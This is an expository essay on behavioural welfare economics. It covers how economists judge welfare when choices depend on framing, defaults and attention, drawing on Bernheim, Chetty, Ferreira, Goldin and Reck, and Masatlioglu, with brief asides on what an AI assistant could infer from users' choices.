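Sometimes a different framing removes the source of the error. Some gamblers believe a fair coin is more likely to land tails after a run of heads, so they pay less for a bet on heads. Bernheim suggests giving the two sides new names before each flip, without telling the gambler which name belongs to which side. The bets have the same odds and payoffs, but the gambler can no longer think one side is due. If factual questions show that he misunderstands probability, Bernheim would discard the bets with the usual names and keep the bets with changing names.

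Excluding choices can also make P* less reliable. Bernheim proposes that if the order of a list affects choices among three or more options but not between two, the analyst could keep only the choices between two. But without the choices from longer lists, P* can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

### Treating one framing as the informed one

The simplest refinement is to rely only on the choices people make under one framing. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, used this approach to study sales tax. American shops typically display prices without the tax and add it at the register. If shoppers buy less when the shelf price includes the tax, the usual labels may be leading them to buy things they would not buy with the full price in mind.

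In early 2006 the researchers ran an experiment in a supermarket in Northern California, where the sales tax was 7.375 percent. For three weeks they attached a second tag below the original price of about 750 cosmetics, hair care accessories and deodorants. The new tag repeated the price before tax and gave the total with tax. They compared sales of these products with sales of other toiletries in the same aisles and of toiletries in two similar stores nearby.

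Sales of the tagged products fell by about 8 percent relative to the comparison groups. For these goods, a 1 percent price rise usually reduces demand by 1 to 1.5 percent, so a price rise equal to the tax would have reduced it by roughly 7 to 11 percent. Chetty and colleagues infer that most shoppers do not normally take the tax into account.

The 750 new tags might have put shoppers off for other reasons, so the researchers also examined beer consumption by state from 1970 to 2003. States charge an excise tax on alcohol, which is part of the displayed price, and a sales tax, which shops add at the register. Increases in the excise tax reduced beer consumption about ten times as much as similar increases in the sales tax.

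To judge welfare, Chetty and colleagues assume that people choose optimally when they can see the full price, and that a tax affects welfare only by changing what people buy. They use shoppers' response to the hidden tax to estimate how much shoppers buy, and shoppers' response to visible prices to estimate what those purchases are worth to them. If a shopper buys a lipstick when the tax is hidden but wouldn't buy it with the full price displayed, the method treats the lipstick as worth less to her than it cost.

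Bernheim accepts the general approach but thinks the study does not prove that the shoppers made a mistake. When Chetty and colleagues surveyed grocery shoppers, the median shopper knew whether tax applied to seven of the eight products listed, so the usual label did not keep them ignorant of the tax. The usual label could still have caused a mistake if shoppers didn't think of the tax at the shelf, but the tax-inclusive tag might also have changed what they cared about. People may weigh a purchase differently when they think about giving money to the government as well as to the shop. In that case, neither choice is necessarily a mistake, and P* should count both.

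The study contains some evidence of the kind Bernheim wants. Before the experiment, the researchers showed students photographs of shelves and asked for the total due at the register for two products. Only 18 percent came within 25 cents of the correct amount with ordinary tags, compared with 75 percent with the added tags. This suggests that people who see ordinary tags tend to leave out the tax, though the students were answering questions in a classroom, not deciding whether to buy. To meet Bernheim's standard, researchers could ask shoppers the same question as they take a product from the shelf, then check whether those who leave out the tax are the ones who buy less when the tag shows it.

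Bernheim describes an experiment he ran with Sandro Ambuehl and Annamaria Lusardi that tests more directly for a misunderstanding. One investment starts at $10 and grows by 6 percent a day for 15 days. Another pays $24 in 15 days. The two are worth almost the same, so a person who would pay more for one than the other is responding to the framing. If he also fails a test on compound interest, the researchers have grounds to exclude his valuation of the first investment and keep his valuation of the second.

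They can then measure how much the misunderstanding might cost him. Suppose he would pay at most p for the investment described by its growth rate and at most q for the one described by its final payment, where q is higher than p. At any price between p and q, he turns down the first investment although it is worth q to him, so he loses at most q − p. If all prices are equally likely, the chance of a price in that range is proportional to q − p, and his average loss there is half of q − p, so his expected loss is proportional to (q − p)².

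The researchers used this measure to test a course in financial education. The course greatly improved people's knowledge of compound interest, and they reported using what they had learned. It also raised their valuations of the harder-to-understand investments, as one would hope if people generally underestimate compounding. Yet it produced no overall welfare gain, because people's choices responded to the motivational parts of the course and not to its substance, so their valuations changed indiscriminately. An assistant that explains a decision therefore cannot assume that the user's later choice is informed. It would also have to check that her understanding affected her choice.

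Goldin and Reck cite the sales-tax study and Hunt Allcott and Dmitry Taubinsky's 2015 study of light bulbs as examples of refinement. They explain that refinement works if researchers can observe choices under a framing in which everyone is known to pick what they most prefer. For defaults and the order of options, they see little reason to think any observed framing meets this requirement. A price that includes tax gives shoppers more information than one that leaves it out, but a form with the first box ticked is no more informative than one with the second box ticked.

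### Asking people which choices they stand by

Ferreira compares three tests of which choices deserve deference, using a 1998 experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen. They offered people a choice of snacks for the following week, then let them choose again when the time came. Of those who had chosen a healthy snack in advance, between 62 and 82 percent switched to an unhealthy one, depending on how hungry they were each time they chose. In Ferreira's version, Norah chooses an apple a week ahead and a Snickers bar on the day.

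| Test | Choices that count | Result for Norah |
|---|---|---|
| Context-independent | All of them, but only agreement produces a ranking | No ranking |
| Reason-based | Those she made after deliberating | Apple, if immediate choices are impulsive |
| Confirmed | Those she would want herself to repeat when someone evaluates her welfare | Snickers, if that is the choice she would want to repeat |

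The context-independent test is P* without any exclusions. Ferreira argues that it gives too much weight to choices a person no longer makes. If Norah used to order pork chops but switched to vegetable roast because she now objects to animal suffering, the test yields no ranking, although she has made up her mind. He thinks the reason-based test is too strict about habits, since people often have good reasons for things they do without thinking.

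Ferreira prefers the confirmed test, in which the person decides which of her choices to exclude. The analyst asks whether she would want herself to make the same choice again, rather than what she expects to choose. Ferreira cites a study by Daniel Benjamin and colleagues in which 929 people said both what they thought they would choose and what they would want themselves to choose in imaginary situations, such as a choice between a job with more sleep and one with more pay. The two answers differed in 28 percent of about 7,300 cases.

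The test does not always produce a ranking. If Norah has smoked for years and now says she wants to stop, the analyst cannot confirm her choices to smoke, but has no record of her choosing not to smoke either. Ferreira would leave the matter open but still support free help for people who want to stop, since this would respect Norah's wish without interfering with smokers who are content.

Ferreira and Bernheim disagree about whether to discard a choice that the person later regrets. Suppose Norah chooses standard travel insurance after careful thought and later wishes she had bought the premium policy, although she understood both. Bernheim would keep her original choice, because regret alone does not show that she misunderstood anything, and discarding the choice would favor her later view over her earlier one. Ferreira would discard it, because he wants to know what is good for her by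 her own judgment at the time of the evaluation. An assistant renewing her policy today has good reason to go by her current view, but that would not show that her original purchase was a mistake.

Her answer can also depend on temporary circumstances. In another of Ferreira's examples, Norah enjoys a trip to the theater one Wednesday. A week later a friend asks if she wants to go again that day, and she says no because she was out drinking the night before. The friend is right not to invite her that afternoon but would be wrong to conclude that she won't want to go the following week.

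Ferreira acknowledges that framing can influence these answers too. He suggests presenting the question in several ways and asking it under favorable conditions, such as after giving people relevant information and impartial advice. The assistant would then need to check for framing effects in the question it was using to decide which earlier answers to trust. Bernheim and Rangel would treat the reply as just one more choice, but Ferreira gives it more authority because he thinks respecting a person means respecting the choices she wants others to respect, not every choice she has made.

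### When neural evidence may justify an exclusion

Brain measurements might help when people's answers are unreliable. Bernheim and Rangel used such evidence to argue that some choices by people with addictions are mistakes. They cited research indicating that a dopamine system learns how well environmental cues predict rewards, and that addictive substances make it exaggerate the connection. Bernheim considers this a sound reason to exclude choices people make when drug-related cues are present, but not to treat every impatient choice as a mistake.

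Louis Yiven Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, sets out four conditions for using neural evidence to judge welfare:

1. The brain signal must reliably track what researchers say it measures, across different tasks and people.
2. Researchers must rule out other models of the decision that have different implications for welfare, or acknowledge that they cannot.
3. They must state and defend what they count as welfare.
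4. They must explain how anyone would use the evidence in practice, including questions of fairness and privacy.

The second condition is hard to meet even for smoking. One theory holds that smokers weigh future costs and benefits consistently, so that starting to smoke is not a mistake. Another holds that cues can override a person's long-term aims. Zhu argues that both theories can predict the same pattern of starting to smoke, response to expected price changes and stated wish to quit. They predict different brain responses when an outcome is better or worse than expected, so brain measurements could in principle distinguish between them, but Zhu finds that existing studies of adolescents do not.

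According to Zhu, neural evidence adds nothing where behavior already measures the error well enough, and no measurement can determine what should count as welfare. A brain scan might help show that a cue changed how someone evaluated a cigarette, but it can't determine whether her long-term aims should take priority over what she wants now. Zhu applies the same reasoning to AI systems trained on human feedback. Their reward signal is a computed quantity, and a designer who treats it as a measure of what is good for users needs a separate argument for doing so. The paper is conceptual, and nobody has yet used its conditions to audit published research.

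### Does refinement bring back outside judgment?

Letting an analyst exclude choices may seem to give her back the power to decide how other people should live. An analyst who thinks people should save more could discard the times they chose to spend, then report that they prefer saving.

Bernheim replies that his test concerns what people understood, not whether they wanted the right things. If a woman knows what apples and pears are like and chooses apples, an analyst may think she is wrong about what makes a good life, but has no objective basis for overruling her. He raises the same objection to other economists, who often treat impatient choices as errors and judge welfare by people's long-term plans. One could just as well argue that people overthink the future and should live more in the moment. He suggests that economists who adopt the long-term standard may be "successful workaholics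 believing that everyone else ought to be more like them".

He also requires evidence that the person would choose differently without the misunderstanding. If Norman never orders salad in any setting, an economist cannot claim that he really prefers it and that habit always stops him from ordering it. This requirement keeps economists from inventing preferences for Norman, but it also keeps them from detecting a mistake he makes under every framing.

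Bernheim's example of a nudge shows how he would compare two framings when neither is informative. Norman knows little about finance and would save nothing if left alone. Advertisements showing happy retirees on cruise ships would lead him to save 10 percent of his income but teach him nothing. If an adviser explained the consequences without making a recommendation, Norman would save 8 percent, or 10 percent if the only alternative were zero. Bernheim excludes the choices Norman makes alone and after the advertisements. He concludes that if individual advice is too expensive to give everyone, the advertisements are better for Norman than nothing, because Norman prefers 10 percent to zero when he understands the decision.

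This reply answers the charge that refinement lets an analyst impose her own goals, because she has to show that someone misunderstood something, and others can check her evidence. But she still has to make judgments of her own. In the sales-tax study, she has to decide whether a dislike of paying the government is something shoppers care about or a side effect of the tag. In Norman's case, she must judge how much he has to understand before his choice counts, and whether the adviser's account was neutral.

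The test can also apply very widely. Bernheim allows that people may ultimately want certain mental states, in which case almost everything they buy is only a means to an end, and they can be wrong about how it will make them feel. He sees little difficulty when people know the options well, as with apples and pears. He admits that some paternalism would be unavoidable if human reasoning were defective everywhere, but says that research has found problems only in limited areas. This is less reassuring for someone considering a first operation or a move abroad, because she has no experience of the outcome. People may be especially likely to ask an assistant for help with such decisions, and an assistant that could discard their answers as uninformed would have considerable power over the result.

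Bernheim's safeguard is to make every exclusion explicit and, where people disagree about one, to work out the results under each view. Sometimes the disagreement matters little. With Andrey Fradkin and Igor Popov, he studied American workplace pensions in which employees tend to stay at the default contribution rate. Employees behave as if changing the rate were extremely costly, but most explanations of this behavior imply that the cost would look very small under another framing. They reached similar conclusions about the best default whether they counted the apparent cost in full or heavily discounted it, because the cost counts only for employees who actually change their rate, and most of those employees act as if changing it costs them little.

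## What can be inferred when each person is seen in only one framing?

P* depends on what the same person would choose in different situations, but most records contain only one choice per person. Each student in the disease problem read one wording, and a new employee joins a company under one set of pension rules. Asking everyone again under another framing is often impractical, and the first question can affect the second answer.

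Goldin and Reck (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2020) show that an economist who sees each person in only one framing can still estimate how many people would choose the same option under both framings, and what share of those people prefer each option. She can do this without knowing who they are.

### The people who choose against the framing

The main example is a hypothetical internet company that wants to use its customers' data to target advertising. If customers have to opt in, 40 percent give permission. If the company has permission by default, 65 percent don't opt out. Customers control their data under both policies, but switching from opt-in to opt-out changes the majority choice from keeping data private to sharing it.

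The method relies on four assumptions:

1. Frame separability: the default does not change which option a customer prefers.
2. Frame exogeneity: the policy a customer happens to face is unrelated to how she would choose under either one. Assigning customers to policies at random guarantees this.
3. The consistency principle: a customer who would make the same choice under both policies prefers what she chooses.
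4. Frame monotonicity: the default moves everyone it affects in the same direction, so no customer gives permission only when she has to opt in.

The consistency principle differs from ordinary revealed preference only for people whose choice would change with the framing. The principle fails when a person makes the same mistake under both framings.

A customer who opts in would also give permission if that were the default, by frame monotonicity. She makes the same choice under either policy, so by the consistency principle she prefers to give permission. Conversely, any consistent chooser who prefers to give permission would opt in if she had to. So the 40 percent who opt in are exactly the consistent choosers who prefer to share their data. By the same argument, the 35 percent who opt out under the other policy are exactly the consistent choosers who prefer privacy.

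Under frame exogeneity, the economist can add these two shares even though they come from different customers. The sum is 75 percent, which is the share of customers who choose consistently. Of these consistent choosers, 40 out of 75, or about 53 percent, prefer to give permission. The remaining 25 percent of customers, whom Goldin and Reck call inconsistent, go along with whichever default they get.

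In general, let Y(0) be the share of people who choose option 1 under the framing that favors option 0, and Y(1) the share who choose it under the framing that favors option 1. Then Y(0) is the share of the population who are consistent and prefer option 1, and 1 − Y(1) is the share who are consistent and prefer option 0. This gives:

share of consistent choosers who prefer option 1 = Y(0) / (Y(0) + 1 − Y(1))

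The formula can be applied to the disease problem if Tversky and Kahneman's two groups of students were comparable and the wording pushed everyone it affected the same way. The certain program was chosen by 22 percent of students under the "die" wording and 72 percent under the "saved" wording. Half of the students would then be consistent choosers, with 22 percent choosing the certain program under both wordings and 28 percent choosing the other program under both. The certain program would therefore be the choice of 44 percent of consistent choosers. With only about 150 students in each group, 44 percent is too close to half to show which program most consistent choosers preferred.

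### A pension plan before and after a change of default

Goldin and Reck apply the method to a large American health care and insurance firm that Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea had studied in 2001. Until April 1998, new employees joined the firm's pension plan only if they signed up. After that, the firm enrolled them automatically, with a contribution of 3 percent of salary, unless they opted out. Under both systems, the firm added 50 cents to each dollar an employee contributed, up to 6 percent of salary, but employees had to stay at the firm for two years to keep its contributions.

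Enrollment was 49.1 percent under opt-in and 85.9 percent under opt-out. So the consistent choosers were the 49.1 percent of employees who signed up under opt-in and the 14.1 percent who declined under opt-out, or 63.2 percent in total. Of these consistent choosers, 77.7 percent preferred enrollment, with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. The other 36.8 percent of employees followed the default.

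One of the assumptions, frame separability, would fail if employees took automatic enrollment as advice from their employer. Goldin and Reck think this is unlikely, because employees who had joined without automatic enrollment did not move their contributions to the new 3 percent default.

Frame exogeneity requires that the date someone joined the firm be unrelated to how she would choose. The researchers consider the two groups of recruits similar, but the *Online Appendix* by Goldin and Reck (2018) reports some differences between the 4,185 employees who joined in the year before the change and the 5,702 who joined in the year after. The later group was younger, and about 58 percent of it earned less than $30,000, compared with 48 percent of the earlier group. The comparison is therefore less reliable than a randomized experiment.

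Frame monotonicity would fail if some employees enrolled only when they had to sign up. Checking this directly would require seeing the same employee under both defaults. Goldin and Reck instead divided employees by pay, age, sex and race, and found that enrollment was higher under opt-out in every group. Lower enrollment under opt-out in any group would have disproved the assumption, but their result does not prove it, because a few employees who defy the default could go unnoticed in a group where most people follow it.

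### From the consistent choosers to everyone

To estimate what all employees prefer, the economist also needs to know what the 36.8 percent who followed the default prefer. If none of them preferred enrollment, the share for the whole workforce would be 49.1 percent, and if all of them did, 85.9 percent. Under the four assumptions, the true share must therefore lie between these two figures, which are the two enrollment rates. Narrowing this range requires another assumption about how inconsistent employees differ from consistent ones.

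| Further assumption | Inconsistent employees who prefer enrollment | All employees who prefer enrollment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100% | 49.1 to 85.9% |
| Preferring enrollment and choosing consistently do not go together less often than chance | 0 to 77.7% | 49.1 to 77.7% |
| Preference is unrelated to consistency | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| Preference is unrelated to consistency among employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
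| Employees go against the default only when enough is at stake for them | 56.1% | 69.2% |

The data give some reason to think that consistent employees were more likely than inconsistent ones to prefer enrollment. Employees earning more than $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those earning less than $20,000, and their consistent choosers were about 41 points more likely to prefer enrollment than consistent choosers in the lower-earning group. Goldin and Reck found the same pattern when they compared all the demographic groups. If the pattern also holds for individuals, at most 77.7 percent of the whole workforce preferred enrollment.

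The 75.0 percent estimate assumes that inconsistent employees have the same preferences as consistent choosers in their demographic group. It is lower than 77.7 percent because inconsistent employees tended to belong to lower-paid groups, where fewer people preferred enrollment. The assumption is reasonable if following the default depends mostly on education, habit or other traits that pay, age, sex and race capture.

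The 69.2 percent estimate comes from a different account of why people follow defaults, in which choosing against a default takes effort and employees make that effort only if they care enough about the result. On this account, the inconsistent employees are those with little to gain or lose, even compared with colleagues of the same age and pay. People who are nearly indifferent split almost evenly, so the model estimates that only 56.1 percent of inconsistent employees favor enrollment. The enrollment rates fit both accounts, so choosing between the estimates requires other evidence about why employees stayed with the default.

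The results for young, low-paid employees show why such evidence matters. In the groups under 30 and earning less than $20,000, most consistent choosers preferred not to enroll. They might have been too focused on the present under both defaults, which would violate the consistency principle, or they might have expected to leave before the firm's contributions became theirs. Goldin and Reck found that the groups least likely to prefer enrollment also had the fewest employees still at the firm after two years. This fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

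Some researchers doubt that inconsistent choosers have a preference to estimate. Bernheim's view that people often form a judgment only when they have to choose would support this doubt. Goldin and Reck allow for it, and say that anyone who shares it can estimate preferences for the consistent choosers alone. The result for the pension plan would then be 77.7 percent of the 63.2 percent of employees who choose consistently, with no estimate for the rest.

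### When a framing pushes people in different directions

Some people choose against a default because it is the default. Goldin and Reck call them frame-defiers. A customer who distrusts a company's defaults, for example, might give permission when she has to opt in but withdraw it when the company assumes it. Because frame-defiers always choose against the framing, the formula wrongly counts them as consistent choosers.

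Random assignment puts the same share of frame-defiers under each policy, so the formula counts equal numbers of them as preferring each option. This pulls its result toward one half. If the pension data include frame-defiers, the share of consistent choosers who prefer enrollment is therefore at least 77.7 percent.

Frame-defiers cause more trouble for estimates about the whole population. Suppose 55 percent of people choose option 1 under the framing that favors option 0, and 60 percent choose it under the framing that favors option 1. With frame monotonicity, between 55 and 60 percent of people must prefer option 1. Without it, the population could look like this:

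| Share of people | Choice when the framing favors option 0 | Choice when the framing favors option 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Option 1 | Option 1 |
| 40% | Option 1 | Option 0 |
| 45% | Option 0 | Option 1 |

Option 1 would get the observed 55 percent under one framing and 60 percent under the other if 15 percent of people chose it under both, 40 percent only under the first, and 45 percent only under the second. The consistency principle does not apply to the 85 percent whose choices change with the framing. If they all prefer option 0, only 15 percent of the population prefers option 1, even though it wins a majority under both framings.

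Goldin and Reck prove that this is the lowest share compatible with the data. The share of frame-defiers cannot exceed the share of people who choose option 0 when the framing favors option 1, which is 1 − Y(1), or 40 percent here. Subtracting this maximum from the 55 percent leaves 15 percent. In the pension data, dropping frame monotonicity lowers the minimum share of employees who prefer enrollment from 49.1 to 35.0 percent and removes the upper limit.

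It would be surprising if 40 percent of people defied a pension default, but other changes of presentation may not push everyone the same way. *Which Way To Nudge?* (Goldin, 2015) observes that simplifying a decision is likely to move different people in different directions. Defaults can also do this when people are choosing an amount. *Different defaults affect different groups differently* (2025) reports that defaults raise or lower average retirement savings depending on what people would otherwise have chosen. A 3 percent default might raise the contributions of someone who would have saved nothing and lower those of someone who would have chosen 6 percent.

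Goldin and Reck extend the method to several framings, which requires a stronger version of frame monotonicity. For example, a form can favor an option both by listing it first and by pre-selecting it. If each feature pushes people toward that option regardless of the other, the economist can compare the form that gives option 1 both advantages with the form that gives both to option 0. A consistent chooser now picks the same option on every version of the form. If pre-selecting an option attracted people when it was listed first but put them off when it was listed second, those two forms would no longer be the extremes, and the method would not work.

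### Why the consistent choosers may be unusual

Goldin gives several reasons why people who resist a framing might want different things from people who follow it. Someone who has made a decision before may already know what she wants, better-educated people tend to choose more consistently, and people under financial pressure may have less attention to spare. Experience, education and income also affect what people prefer. For example, drivers who have often bought car insurance may be harder to sway with a default, but they are also likely to be older and may feel differently about risk.

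The direction of this relationship can vary between decisions. Goldin notes that poorer people may choose more consistently when a decision involves sums that matter to them but richer people would hardly notice. Economists therefore cannot apply the same correction to every decision.

The difference matters most to someone who has to pick a framing for everybody. Goldin imagines a sandwich shop that can display either apples or oranges more prominently. Two-thirds of the customers are consistent choosers, and 70 percent of them prefer apples. Only 40 percent of the inconsistent third do. Overall, 60 percent of customers prefer apples. But the display affects only the inconsistent customers, and 60 percent of them prefer oranges, so the shop should display oranges more prominently if it wants as many customers as possible to get the fruit they prefer.

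Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had suggested favoring the option that a majority chooses whichever framing is used. Goldin shows that this rule relies on consistent choosers, whom the display does not affect, and leaves out what inconsistent choosers prefer. When the oranges are more prominent, only consistent choosers who prefer apples still take apples, so apples can win a majority only if these customers make up more than half of all customers.

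If the shop could find a neutral way to ask, it could work out what the inconsistent customers want. Suppose it hides both baskets for a week, everyone then asks for the fruit they prefer, and 60 percent ask for apples. The earlier data show that consistent customers who prefer apples make up about 46.7 percent of all customers, so the remaining 13.3 percent must be inconsistent customers who prefer apples, or 40 percent of the inconsistent third. This calculation requires a refinement like the one Chetty and colleagues used for sales tax, and it is valid only if hiding the baskets removes the bias.

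### Changing how easily people are swayed

When no such framing exists, Goldin and Reck suggest using a decision quality instrument instead, which is something that changes how strongly a framing affects people without changing what they prefer. For example, time pressure, a complicated opt-out form or having to remember a ten-digit number might make people more likely to accept a default. Researchers can vary one of these at random and see which choices change.

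Suppose the internet company tests a simpler privacy form. With the original form, 40 percent of customers give permission under opt-in and 65 percent under opt-out. With the simpler form, 45 percent do under opt-in and 50 percent under opt-out. The default now affects 5 percent of customers instead of 25 percent, so the share of consistent choosers has risen from 75 to 95 percent.

Twenty percent of customers started choosing consistently. The share of all customers who are consistent and prefer to give permission rose from 40 to 45 percent. So only a quarter of the newly consistent customers (5 of the 20 percentage points) prefer to give permission, compared with 53 percent of those who were consistent all along.

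The simpler form also narrows the possible share of all customers who prefer to give permission, from between 40 and 65 percent to between 45 and 50 percent. These customers are therefore not a majority, although they were a majority of the consistent choosers under the original form.

The method assumes that the simpler form makes nobody less consistent and does not change what customers prefer. A form that explained the data policy more fully might change their preferences as well as reduce the effect of the default. Goldin and Reck also warn that if the instrument changes only a few people's behavior, the estimate will be imprecise and may be badly biased in small samples.

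Even with a good instrument, the economist learns nothing directly about people who remain inconsistent. She can extend the trend to them by testing several forms or by assuming a statistical relationship between consistency and preference. Goldin and Reck had no such instrument for the pension plan, but they suggest that an employer could create one by randomly offering some employees financial counseling or an easier way to choose.

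### Why randomizing the wording is not neutral

A simpler response to framing effects is to show each wording to half the people and combine the results. Goldin and Reck point out that this pulls the combined share choosing each option toward one half. Inconsistent choosers all follow the wording they see, so they split evenly between the options.

Suppose 60 percent of voters in a referendum are consistent choosers, and 75 percent of those support the proposal. Their support contributes 45 percentage points to the yes vote. The other 40 percent follow the wording, so randomly assigning each wording to half the voters adds another 20 points. The proposal gets 65 percent and fails if it needs two-thirds, even though 75 percent of the consistent choosers support it.

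If c is the share of consistent choosers and s is the share of them who choose option 1, the combined share choosing option 1 is cs + (1 − c)/2. This equals ½ + c(s − ½), so randomizing multiplies the distance from one half by c. If frame monotonicity holds, the combined result favors the same option as the majority of consistent choosers, but it makes that majority look smaller. In the pension data, enrollment would have been 67.5 percent if each default had applied to half the employees, compared with 77.7 percent among the consistent choosers.

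Randomizing the ballots stops whoever writes the question from favoring one side. But an inconsistent voter's choice now depends on which ballot she happened to receive, and counting it as her view is no more justified than before.

### What an assistant with many users could learn

An assistant with many users could in principle collect the data for Goldin and Reck's method by showing each user one of two framings at random. It might find, as in the privacy example, that 75 percent of users choose consistently and that 53 percent of those consistent users prefer to share their data.

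The assistant could not determine from these figures what to do for a particular user. Suppose she accepts a default that shares her data. Of every 65 users who do so, 40 would also have opted in and 25 would not. All 65 made the same choice, so the assistant can't tell whether she is one of the 40. Knowing her age or income might improve its guess, but the assistant would still be applying an average to her. Goldin notes that the same difficulty arises when a company tailors its presentation to each customer.

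An assistant learns more from a single choice when the user goes against the framing. If she opts in to sharing her data when privacy is the default, frame monotonicity implies that she would also have shared it if sharing were the default. So an assistant that expects a user to pick an option could present the choice in the framing that favors the alternative. If she picks the expected option anyway, the assistant can infer that she is a consistent chooser across those two framings. If she picks the alternative, the assistant can't tell whether she prefers it or was following the framing.

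This shortcut is only as reliable as the assistant's knowledge of how the framing affects the individual user. Other users' choices can show that more people share their data when sharing is the default. But a user who distrusts defaults would opt in when sharing is off by default and look like a consistent chooser, even though she would have opted out if it had been on.

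## Does a choice that survives every framing show what is good for the person?

Goldin and Reck assume a consistency principle, under which a user who would choose the same option under every default prefers that option. The principle fails when something other than the tested framings leads her to the wrong option every time.

### Mistakes that no default reveals

Goldin and Reck consider, as one case, people who are biased toward the present. Suppose an employee can take an $80 bonus today or leave it in a savings plan and receive $100 in a year. Half the forms pre-select the payment and half pre-select the plan. Suppose also that she multiplies the value of any delayed reward by β = 0.7, and by an ordinary discount of δ = 0.95 for each year of waiting. The $100 is then worth 0.7 × 0.95 × 100 = $66.50 to her when she decides, so she takes the $80 whichever form she gets. Goldin and Reck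 measure welfare in this example by the ordinary discount alone. By that measure the $100 is worth $95, so taking the $80 is a mistake, and she makes it under both defaults.

Her choice would reverse if both rewards were delayed. If she had to choose now between $80 in five years and $100 in six, she would choose the $100, because neither reward would be immediate and β would apply equally to both. The timing of a choice is also a framing, so an assistant that varied only the default had not tried every framing. Once the assistant includes both timings, P* ranks neither amount above the other, and Bernheim would object to assuming that the long-term view is right.

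Testing a choice under more framings does not help someone who has the facts wrong. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Sunstein, 2020) describes Jerry Lancaster, who is overweight and would like to diet but tends to order high-calorie lunches without knowing how many calories they contain. A restaurant could reorder its menu or rename its dishes without correcting his belief. An assistant could tell him the calorie counts and see whether he orders something else. Information might not be enough for Edward Ullner, another of Sunstein's characters, who takes no precautions in a pandemic because he doesn't expect to fall ill. If he is unrealistically optimistic, he may read accurate statistics and conclude that they apply only to other people.

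Sunstein proposes that outsiders should presume that people are the best judges of their own well-being, to the extent that they are adequately informed and sufficiently unbiased. He thinks this condition applies to almost every choice, because people choose almost everything as a means to some broader aim, and they can be wrong about whether it will serve that aim. For example, a user might turn down a job abroad however the offer is worded, because she wrongly predicts that she would be lonely there.

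A person can also fail to foresee how a choice will change her. *Behavioral Decisions and Welfare* (Dalton and Ghosal, 2011) gives the example of someone deciding whether to drink alcohol. The drink is worth 1 to her, and being drunk is worth −2. She assumes her choice won't affect her state of mind, so a drink seems to add 1 whether she imagines herself drunk or sober. She therefore drinks every time and ends up with −1, instead of the 0 she would get by not drinking. Her choices satisfy the standard consistency axioms, but Bernheim could still exclude them if there were evidence that she misunderstood what drinking leads to.

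Over time, the same process can produce adaptive preferences, which adjust to the life a person already leads. Each choice affects her state of mind, which affects her next choice, until she settles into a pattern she might not have chosen if she had foreseen it. Suppose a man has worked for years without a holiday and has come to want none. He would turn down a week's leave however his employer described it. If he understands the offer, Bernheim's test gives no reason to disregard his answer. Someone who thinks the leave would be good for him has to argue that he would want it if he had lived differently, and rewording the offer cannot test that. Dalton and Ghosal show that an observer can compare choices in two scenarios to detect whether adaptive preferences have left a person worse off, but only in specific circumstances.

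*Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim 2008) describes a man who makes no mistake when choosing how to divide a cash prize. He can split it equally with a partner or keep it all, and he always splits it because keeping it all would make him feel guilty. He might be happiest if someone else gave him the whole prize, since he would then have the money without the guilt. Asking him whether he wants this wouldn't reveal it, because saying yes would make him responsible for the result. He could therefore choose the equal split in every possible situation and still be happier if someone else gave him the whole prize.

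Bernheim used this case to argue that choices cannot reveal well-being without untestable assumptions, and that economists should define welfare by choice instead. An assistant can defer to the man without accepting that definition. The decision is his to make, and he may care more about treating his partner fairly than about his own happiness. But his consistency does not show that sharing makes him happiest.

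### What a conflict can reveal

Conflicting choices can be more informative than P* allows. Standard revealed preference assumes that a person considered everything on the menu. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, drop this assumption. In their model, a person has one fixed ranking but may overlook some options, and she picks the best of those she notices. Suppose a shopper makes these choices:

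| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| x, y, z | x |
| x, y | y |
| x, z | z |

P* ranks x neither above nor below y, because she chooses x from the full menu and y from the pair. For the same reason, it does not rank x against z.

Masatlioglu and colleagues add one assumption about attention, which is that removing an option the person had overlooked does not change which other options she considers. The ranking then follows in four steps:

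1. When z disappears from the full menu, she switches from x to y.
2. If she had overlooked z, its removal would have changed nothing, so she must have noticed it.
3. She picked x from the full menu although she had noticed z, so she prefers x to z.
4. When y disappears instead, she switches from x to z. By the same reasoning, she had noticed y and prefers x to y.

So x is her favorite, and she must have overlooked it when she chose from each pair. This could happen if x is hard to find and she searches thoroughly only when the decision is difficult. If she sees both y and z, she can't easily decide between them, so she looks further and finds x. If she sees only one of them, she takes it and stops looking.

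The assumption about attention is plausible for someone who does not know that an option exists, since she cannot react to its disappearance. It is less plausible when the options compete for her attention. If a crowded web page drops a hotel she had not noticed, she may then notice another one that she had missed.

Masatlioglu and colleagues can infer how a person ranks her options only from choices that violate the standard axioms. If her choices satisfy the axioms, she may have noticed only the options she chose. An assistant whose user chose the same option under every framing would therefore need separate evidence that she had considered the alternatives, such as records of what she looked at.

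Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, make a general case for using models in this way. They assume that a person has underlying preferences that reflect her welfare, and that irrelevant details distort them. The analyst proposes an explanation of the distortion, tests whether it fits the choices and, if it does, uses it to infer the underlying preferences.

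In Rubinstein and Salant's first example, a person chooses among a, b and c, which always appear in alphabetical order. On Mondays she takes c if she can and otherwise a. On Fridays she takes a if she can and otherwise c. P* ranks neither a nor c above the other. Rubinstein and Salant suggest that she takes the first option that is good enough or, if none is, the best one available. On Mondays she passes over a to reach c, so a must fall below her standard that day and c must meet it, which means she prefers c to a. On Fridays her standard is lower, and she takes a because it comes first.

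Her choices can also rule out an explanation. Suppose she could not go back to options she had passed over, and had to take the last one if none was good enough. When c is available on Mondays, she passes over both a and b, so neither can be good enough, and she would have to take b from {a, b}. But she takes a, so this version is wrong.

### Agreement that points the wrong way

If people overlook options, P* can even rank two options in the wrong order. Masatlioglu and colleagues show this with a supermarket that has two aisles, each with room for two products. Suppose the products are drinks, and a shopper prefers juice to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. She visits only the first aisle. The store puts tea and cocoa there whenever it has them. Coffee and tea come in boxes too large to share an aisle. The store puts juice in the first aisle only if there is room after placing everything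 else.

Whenever the store has tea, the coffee is in the second aisle, where she never sees it. So she never buys coffee when tea is available, and she buys tea when the store has only those two. P* therefore ranks tea above coffee, although she prefers coffee.

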